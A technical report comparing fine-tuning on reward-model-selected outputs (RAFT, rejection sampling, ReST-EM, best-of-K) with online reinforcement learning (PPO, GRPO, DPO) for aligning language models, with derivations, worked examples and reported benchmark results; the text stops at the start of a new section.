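# Fine-tuning on outputs selected by a reward model, compared with online reinforcement learning, for aligning language models

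## The two training loops and the terms they share

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make its outputs useful, accurate and acceptable to readers. Much of post-training relies on a second model or a program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score for how good the output is.

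Developers can use such scores in two ways. In filtered fine-tuning, they generate many outputs, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), they generate new outputs at every update, or every few updates, and train on both good and bad outputs, making the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so.

### The language model as a policy

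A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities along an output is the probability of the whole output, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy. A rollout is one complete output sampled from it. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are; repeated sampling from a low-entropy policy yields the same few kinds of output.

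Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce example outputs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, a description of an open-source training framework, give its loss in the standard form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A token the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11, so training raises the probability of whatever text the examples contain. The sum usually covers only the output tokens. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

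This loss is computed the same way whether a person or a model wrote the example. Filtered fine-tuning replaces the human-written demonstrations of the classic pipeline with selected model outputs.

### Reward models and verifiers

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good answer themselves, and reward models make use of this. Annotators, who may be people or AI systems, choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model on many such comparisons to return a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score once the model has read the whole text.

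The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scored output, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that annotators made:

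$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, so the loss does not directly justify comparing scores from different prompts.

A reward model estimates quality, and it makes mistakes. The reward model in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), trained for experiments on helpful and harmless dialogue, agreed with the human choice on about 75% of validation pairs. Training a language model hard to raise the reward model's score can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

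A verifier is a program that checks an output against a known correct answer and returns pass or fail. It may compare the final number of a mathematical solution with the answer key, or run generated code against tests. It doesn't need to be trained on preferences, but it works only for tasks with a checkable answer, and its check can be shallow. *STaR* (2022), which trained a model on its own successful reasoning, notes as a limitation that questions with only two possible answers yield many poor solutions, because a guess is right half the time.

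Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels of correct and incorrect to predict the probability that an output is correct. This report does not count them as verifiers, because their prediction is still an estimate.

Training for conversation, helpfulness or safety mostly needs a reward model, while much recent research on mathematics uses a verifier. Results obtained with a verifier may not carry over to a reward model, because the policy can learn to exploit a reward model in ways that an answer key does not allow. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with both. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the model's reasoning-focused RL stage used only rule-based rewards, and a later stage added preference rewards from a model for helpfulness and safety.

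### Filtered fine-tuning

The loop has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K outputs for each from the generating model, usually the current policy.
2. Score every output with a reward model or a verifier.
3. For each prompt, keep the output with the highest score, or every output that passes the verifier, and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the kept outputs with the ordinary SFT loss.
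5. Optionally, make the fine-tuned policy the new generating model and return to step 1.

A round is one cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning. Best-of-K means sampling K outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. A developer can also use best-of-K without training, by generating K answers to each user's question and showing only the best, but then every answer shown requires K generations. Dong and colleagues interpret their loop as training the model towards what best-of-K would select, so that a single sample becomes nearly as good. They repeat the rounds until the reward stops improving.

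Generation and training are separate jobs, so the operator can load one model at a time: the policy to generate outputs, the reward model to score them, and the policy again for training.

The procedure has several precursors and goes by several names. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a slow tree search found strong moves in the board game Hex, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. In 2022, *STaR* applied a similar cycle to language models, fine-tuning on reasoning that had reached the correct answer and then repeating the process. RAFT and RRHF, both from April 2023, filtered outputs with a learned reward. ReST followed in August 2023.

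Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, treat RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) as two names for one algorithm, and Lambert calls the same four steps rejection sampling. In papers on language models, "expert iteration" generally means this loop too, with plain sampling in place of the tree search. *STaR* is a variant that, as Xiong and colleagues point out, restarts from the original pre-trained model in each round, generates only one output per problem, and gives the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it failed. Its training step is still ordinary SFT on filtered solutions, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes it that way. Other writers use the abbreviation RFT for reinforcement fine-tuning, which is online RL.

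### Online reinforcement learning

Online RL also generates and scores, but it does something different with the scores:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample one or more outputs for each from the current policy.
2. Score every output with a reward model or a verifier.
3. Turn each score into an advantage, a number that is positive if the output did better than expected for that prompt and negative if it did worse.
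4. Update the policy so that tokens in outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in outputs with a negative advantage less so.
5. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The expected score in step 3 is called the baseline. Algorithms differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline and how much one batch can change the policy.

**Proximal policy optimization (PPO).** Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to make several updates on each batch. After the first update, however, the outputs no longer come from quite the same policy as the one in training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that repeated updates on the same data often lead to destructively large changes. Their remedy compares the new probability of each token with its probability under the policy that generated it, in the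 ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises a clipped objective, where $A_t$ is the advantage:

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective further, and the same is true of lowering it below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it still gives a gradient to correct a token's probability when an update has moved it in the wrong direction.

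Schulman and colleagues tested ways of limiting each update on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring each task so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, the best version that used a penalty instead averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. The tasks didn't involve language and the networks were small, so the results are better evidence for limiting updates in general than for using any particular value of $\epsilon$ with a language model.

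PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come. For language models, PPO uses four models, which Hu and colleagues list as the actor (the policy), the critic (the value model), the reward model and the reference model.

**The KL penalty.** The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from it: sample outputs from the policy and average $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. The usual objective of RL from human feedback subtracts this quantity from the reward:

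$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that the policy produces ten times as often as the reference model loses 0.23 from its reward. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and helps preserve variety. It limits the policy's total movement since the start of RL, whereas the clip limits movement since the last batch was generated. Filtered fine-tuning can also use a KL penalty, which Dong and colleagues offer as an option, subtracting the same log-ratio from each output's score before ranking.

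**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO).** DeepSeek introduced GRPO while training a mathematics model. It dispenses with the value model and instead samples a group of K outputs for the same prompt, using the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

and every token in the output receives the same advantage. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the tokens and outputs in the group, with the KL term in the loss and not in the reward:

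$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the last term, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it. Both use a verifier, but GRPO works equally well with a reward model's scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

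**Direct preference optimization (DPO).** DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the KL-penalised objective above, trains the policy on pairs of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ by minimising the contrastive loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

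The loss widens the gap between the two outputs' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

### One prompt through both loops

Suppose the prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. The policy generates eight outputs. Two end with the correct answer, 72 kilometres per hour, and six end with wrong answers, such as 450, which comes from multiplying instead of dividing. A verifier returns 1 for each correct output and 0 for each wrong one.

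In filtered fine-tuning, the two correct outputs go into the training set with weight 1 each, and the other six get weight 0. The policy becomes more likely to write solutions like the correct ones. The wrong solutions lose probability only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

In GRPO, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages sum to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so the total weight on making wrong outputs less likely equals the total weight on making correct ones more likely. At the first update after sampling, when every ratio $\rho$ equals 1 and the clip has no effect, these advantages act as weights just as the filter's 1s and 0s do, leaving aside the KL term and the averaging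 over length.

The exact figures depend on how the group's standard deviation is computed, which *OR Else* (2026) mentions differs between implementations. The figures above come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by eight; dividing by seven would give +1.62 and −0.54. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as Xiong and colleagues do, doesn't change the figures, because the normalisation removes the difference.

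GRPO's weights also change with the difficulty of the prompt, while the filter's do not:

| Correct outputs out of eight | Filter: weight of each correct output | GRPO: each correct output | GRPO: each wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to keep | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

GRPO gives great weight to a rare success on a hard prompt and to a rare failure on an easy one. When all eight outputs are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt in either loop. (The standard deviation is then zero, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little in either loop. *STaR* reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin to improve in the filtered loop, even on arithmetic.

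If a reward model replaced the verifier in the example, best-of-eight would keep exactly one output, even if all eight were bad. That output could be a fluent wrong answer.

### Three differences between the loops

The two loops usually differ in where the outputs come from, how often the generating model changes, and whether low-scoring outputs affect training.

Online RL uses on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current policy, or outputs from a copy only a few updates old. The SFT loss can be computed on any text, so a filtered dataset can also contain off-policy data: outputs from an earlier version of the policy, another model or a person. RRHF, as Dong and colleagues describe it, used data from diverse sources, whereas RAFT mainly used the trained model's own outputs.

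The refresh interval is the number of training updates between replacements of the model that generates the data. PPO makes a few passes over each batch and then samples again. A single round of filtered fine-tuning never refreshes the model, and a loop of several rounds refreshes it once per round. Rounds can be short enough to make filtered fine-tuning nearly online. For example, Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT with the same settings as GRPO, drawing 1,024 prompts per iteration and four outputs for each. Their variant RAFT++ adds PPO's ratio and clip but still trains only on the highest-scoring outputs.

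Filtered fine-tuning does not train on low-scoring outputs, while GRPO gives them a negative weight. DPO also trains on them, using them as the rejected response in each pair, even when the dataset is fixed before training. Comparing RAFT with GRPO on the same sampling schedule therefore nearly isolates the effect of low-scoring outputs, though the two methods also weight correct answers differently. Comparing one filtered round with a full PPO run changes both the refresh interval and the use of low-scoring outputs, and often the data source as well, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of these.

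## What each method optimises

Filtered fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning make the same update when rewards are pass or fail, the outputs are fresh samples from the current policy, and the developer makes a single update before sampling again. Arguments that filtered fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning start from this special case, and the two methods' updates diverge as training departs from it.

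### One update on fresh samples

Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The policy's success rate on a prompt is

$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and online RL tries to raise its average over prompts. For that it needs the gradient $\nabla p$, the direction of change in the parameters $\theta$ that raises $p$ fastest. Only the policy's probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, so

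$$\nabla p = \sum_y r\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this average from a batch. For $B$ prompts with one output each, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the estimator as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

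Every wrong output has $r_i = 0$, so its term is zero. The remaining terms sum $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct outputs, which is the direction SFT on the filtered batch moves the model. The two updates are identical if SFT also divides by $B$. If SFT instead divides by the number of outputs kept, the direction is the same but the step is longer, four times as long when a quarter of the outputs pass.

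Online RL usually gives wrong outputs a negative weight, but on fresh samples this does not change the expected gradient. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward has no effect on the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla p - b \cdot 0 = \nabla p.$$

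Suppose a policy has a single parameter $z$ and answers correctly with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. At $p = 0.9$, the filter's update averages 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, correct answers contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 and wrong ones contribute 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.081, which also adds up to 0.09. The baseline leaves the expected update unchanged but changes how noisy the estimate is, and nine-tenths of the update now comes from wrong answers, which make up only a tenth of the samples.

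### More updates on the same samples

After the first update, the outputs in the batch come from the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The correct policy gradient then weights each output by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, and plain SFT has no such weight. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what SFT optimises instead. For any positive number, $\rho \geq 1 + \log \rho$. Applied to the average success rate $J$, this gives

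$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho\, r] \;\geq\; J(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r \log \rho].$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the RL objective and, apart from constants, is the log-likelihood of the correct outputs, which filtered fine-tuning maximises. The two sides have the same value and gradient at $\rho = 1$, but diverge as the policy changes. A correct output contributes 2 to the RL objective and 1.69 to the bound if its probability has doubled, or 0.1 and −1.30 respectively if its probability has fallen to a tenth.

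Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) heavily penalises a policy that gives very low probability to any correct output in the dataset, whereas expected reward is the same whichever correct output the policy produces. SFT run to convergence on one dataset reproduces the old policy's correct outputs in the same proportions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) concludes that, without negative examples, the policy stays close to the source of its data, which limits progress until the developer samples new outputs.

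Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A reference policy picks each equally often, so the filtered dataset contains twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT on this dataset yields a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, while RL would learn to pull right every time and get a reward of 1.

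Qin and Springenberg say the shortfall arises because SFT cannot use failures. But resampling also closes it, even though failures are still discarded. A second round of filtering, using samples from the new policy, earns 0.90, a third earns 0.94, and further rounds approach 1. The example also depends on the same action sometimes passing and sometimes failing. If the verifier's result for a given output were always the same, a perfectly fitted filtered policy would produce only correct outputs after one round.

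The proposed remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each kept output's loss by an estimate of the ratio $\rho$, which tightens the bound. In the lever example, it recovers the best policy from the filtered data alone. For long texts, the ratio is a product of many token ratios and can become very large, so the method clips or smooths it.

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of the correction in a loop that makes several updates per batch. They used a verifier to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Plain RAFT averaged 52.3% over three benchmarks, and RAFT++, which adds the ratio and the clip, averaged 56.1%. Adding the ratio without the clip did worse than plain RAFT. Both versions train only on the highest-scoring outputs, so the difference comes from reusing samples, and it is large for a loop that refreshes its data so often.

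### Data from another model

If another model $\mu$ wrote the outputs, even the first update differs from the policy gradient. SFT on the correct ones follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\Big],$$

provided the policy gives some probability to every correct output of $\mu$. This is a policy gradient with the reward multiplied by $\mu/\pi_\theta$. A correct solution that the other model writes with probability 0.1 and the policy with probability 0.001 counts as if its reward were 100. The most heavily rewarded outputs are those least like the policy's own.

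Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that the reward implicit in ordinary SFT is problematic and may severely restrict how well the model generalises. Their alternative, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, reweights the loss by token probabilities. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that Dynamic Fine-Tuning helps in some reasoning domains but is unstable in other tasks.

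Qin and Springenberg used their importance weights to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated solutions written by another model. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. They had no access to the other model's probabilities and used those of their own starting model instead, so the weights were not the ones the theory calls for.

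### How much each prompt counts

So far each correct output has had the same weight. Many implementations rescale the weights within each prompt, which changes how much easy and hard prompts influence the update. A prompt's expected contribution to the update is $w(p)\nabla p$, where $w(p)$ depends on the scheme.

If the developer keeps all correct outputs and divides by a fixed number, $w = 1$, as shown above.

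If each prompt counts equally, the developer averages over a prompt's correct outputs, or keeps just one of them. Correct outputs make up a share $p$ of all samples, so the average over them is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]}{p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p,$$

and $w = 1/p$. This holds for prompts with at least one correct output. A prompt with none contributes nothing, so with K samples the weight is smaller by the factor $1-(1-p)^K$, a qualification that *ANCORA* (2026) makes explicit.

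In GRPO, the advantage for a large group is $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting $p$ does not change the expected gradient, but dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ does, so $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This ignores the KL term, the clip and the division by output length.

| Scheme | Weight on $\nabla p$ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1, K = 8 | p = 0.9, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct outputs count equally | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
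| All prompts count equally | $1/p$ | 10 | 1.11 | 5.7 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The expected step is the weight multiplied by $\nabla p$, which also varies with $p$. In the one-parameter policy above, $\nabla p = p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at success rates of both 0.1 and 0.9. The expected steps at these two rates are both 0.09 when all correct outputs count equally, 0.9 and 0.1 when all prompts count equally, and both 0.3 for GRPO with a large group.

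Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, express the same differences as objectives. REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$, rejection sampling the average of $\log p$, and GRPO the average of $\arcsin \sqrt{p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are the weights in the table, with a factor of one half for GRPO. Each function rises with $p$, so a model that could answer every prompt perfectly would maximise all three. The choice of objective matters when improving on one prompt worsens performance on another, or when training stops early. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much expected reward as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9, but the first improvement adds 0.69 to $\log p$ and the second adds 0.12. Both add the same amount to $\arcsin \sqrt{p}$.

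There is also a link to how often a model succeeds in several attempts. Write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k outputs is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k} \nabla\, \text{pass@}k,$$

and that RL on expected reward keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on prompts where success is rare. According to *RL2ML* (2026), averaging over the successes among K samples optimises exactly the first K terms. That agrees with the factor in *ANCORA*: the first K terms add up to $\nabla p \cdot (1-(1-p)^K)/p$. With one sample per prompt the weight is 1, and it moves towards $1/p$ as the developer samples more. A larger K in filtered fine-tuning can therefore change the objective as well as the amount of data.

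The practical effect of the weighting is less clear. Xiong and colleagues found that normalising rewards within a prompt had minimal impact in their ablations on mathematics with a verifier.

### The claim that GRPO is supervised fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO as used on language models reduces to a form of iterated supervised fine-tuning. They start from the GRPO objective, drop the KL penalty, and assume that every ratio $\rho$ lies inside the clipping range. The verifier marks each whole output correct or wrong, and every token in an output receives the same advantage. Under these conditions, the objective splits into a weighted sum over correct outputs and a weighted sum over wrong ones. Following its gradient raises the log-likelihood of the correct outputs and lowers that of the wrong ones.

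The algebra is sound under those assumptions. Samineni and colleagues call the result filtered iterative SFT, but its second sum lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and ordinary filtered fine-tuning has no such term. Their method also samples from the current policy throughout. These two features most clearly separate online RL from SFT on a stored dataset, so the equivalence depends partly on what the paper calls SFT.

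Their experiments used a verifier and compared GRPO with versions that give every kept output equal weight. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy for two small Qwen-2.5 models, in per cent, was:

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
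| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| SFT loss, correct outputs only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| SFT loss, raised on correct and lowered on wrong outputs | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The version that trains on both correct and incorrect outputs stays within two points of GRPO in three of the four cases and is 5.5 points behind in the fourth. On Countdown, training on correct outputs alone beats GRPO with the smaller model but is 18 points behind with the larger one. These results support the claim that GRPO's exact weights often matter little, but not that GRPO and filtered fine-tuning are interchangeable.

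The equivalence concerns a single update, so it cannot establish Samineni and colleagues' further inference that current RL methods may only refine abilities the base model already has. A policy that resamples after each of many updates can produce outputs that its starting version almost never would.

The analysis explains one side effect of GRPO, which is that wrong outputs get longer. Dividing an output's advantage by its length makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong output than for a short one. On Countdown, wrong outputs grew substantially longer late in training under GRPO and under the version that used both correct and wrong outputs, but not under training on correct outputs alone.

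### Filtering and fine-tuning as expectation-maximisation

The equivalence above covers one update, but filtered fine-tuning usually makes many updates in each round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, justify the whole round with expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting the model to the estimate. They tested their version of filtered fine-tuning, ReST-EM, on mathematics and code with pass/fail rewards.

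The derivation is short for such rewards. Let $q$ be any distribution over correct outputs for a prompt. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; -\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses the $q$ that maximises the right-hand side. The solution is the policy restricted to its correct outputs, $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)/p(x)$, for which the two sides are equal. Sampling from the policy and discarding failures draws from exactly this distribution. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and brings $\pi_\theta$ closer to it by maximising the log-likelihood of samples from $q$, which is supervised fine-tuning.

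Averaged over the training prompts, each round then satisfies

$$\log p_{\text{new}} \;\geq\; -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) \;\geq\; -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \log p_{\text{old}},$$

so the average log success rate never falls. Singh and colleagues state this guarantee for the lower bound, and it carries over to $\log p$ because the E-step makes the bound exact.

The guarantee assumes that the E-step uses the full distribution of correct outputs. In practice the developer has only a few samples per prompt, and the model can fit them closely while assigning less probability to other correct solutions. Prompts with no correct sample contribute nothing to training. The M-step must also produce a policy that fits $q$ at least as well as the old one. Training that starts from the old policy and improves the fit meets this condition, but ReST-EM restarts from the base model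 in every round to limit overfitting, so each round must first regain the old policy's fit. The guarantee covers only the training prompts, and it concerns outputs that pass the check, regardless of their true quality.

Even when all of this holds, the average success rate can fall, because EM improves the average log success rate instead. Suppose success on a hard prompt rises from 0.01 to 0.1 while success on an easy one drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The average log success rate improves from −2.36 to −1.50, but the average success rate falls from 0.455 to 0.30.

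The loss that Singh and colleagues write for ReST-EM avoids this problem because it omits the factor $1/p(x)$ from $q$. All correct outputs therefore count equally, and the prompt weight is 1. Qin and Springenberg's inequality then applies directly, so under the same assumptions about sampling and fitting, an M-step that raises the expected log-likelihood of the correct outputs also raises the average success rate.

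### Graded rewards and best-of-K

A reward model returns a number instead of a verdict, and best-of-K uses only the ranking of those numbers. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's outputs for a prompt that score no higher than $y$. When ties are negligible, the best of K samples is $y$ with probability close to

$$\pi^{(K)}(y \mid x) = K\, F(y)^{K-1}\, \pi(y \mid x).$$

The first SFT update on the best of K sampled outputs has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE with the reward replaced by $K F^{K-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. For K = 8, this substitute reward is 8 for the best output, 3.8 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.06 for the median. SFT gives the winning output the same weight whether it wins by a narrow or a wide margin, whereas the size of the margin also affects updates in online RL.

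Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, examine how far best-of-K moves from the policy that generated the samples. The formula in common use is

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi^{(K)} \,\|\, \pi\big) = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The KL divergence follows from the expression above. $F$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples, and $\log F$ averages $-1/K$ for the best of K, so $\log(K F^{K-1})$ averages $\log K - (K-1)/K$. For K = 8, this is 1.20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

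The formula is exact for continuous scores without ties. For language models, which have a finite set of outputs, Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the divergence. If no output has probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$. This is negligible for long texts, because the model almost never produces the same one twice, but the error can be large for short answers. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. For K = 8 it is 0.67, little more than half the formula's value.

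Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of eight samples then scores on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With reward measured in standard deviations, this policy raises the mean by $1/\beta$ and has a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats from $\pi$. At 1.20 nats, the divergence for best-of-8, it raises the mean by $\sqrt{2 \times 1.20} = 1.55$. Best-of-8 therefore achieves about 92% of the largest possible gain at that divergence.

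Real RL runs may fall well below the optimum. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-K had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularised RL. Win rate here means how often an output beats one from the reference policy. For best-of-K, it cannot exceed K/(K+1), which is 89% for K = 8.

### Why rounds compound

One round of best-of-K turns the distribution function of scores $F$ into $F^K$, because the best of K samples falls below a given score only if all K do. If fine-tuning reproduced the resulting distribution perfectly, a second round would start from $F^K$. Three rounds of best-of-4 would give

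$$F \;\to\; F^4 \;\to\; F^{16} \;\to\; F^{64},$$

which is the distribution of best-of-64. The three rounds use 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. With normal scores the gain is about 2.34 standard deviations.

KL divergence also compounds across rounds. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from its predecessor, but the final policy is 3.17 nats from the original, well above the 1.91 nats obtained by summing the rounds. A developer who monitors only the change within each round will underestimate the total drift.

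Real training falls short of this calculation because the model has to learn a whole distribution from one selected output per prompt. If it memorises that output, the next round draws four copies of the same text and the result stays at best-of-4. If it learns too little from the output, the next round starts from a distribution closer to $F$ than to $F^4$. Progress depends on the model generalising from selected outputs across many prompts while keeping enough variety for the next selection. The calculation also concerns the reward model's score, and repeated selection favours outputs that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

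## Scoring and selecting the model's own outputs

In each filtering round, the developer decides how many outputs to sample per prompt, how varied to make them, and which to keep. Dong and colleagues varied several of these settings in RAFT, using a learned reward model and the SFT loss.

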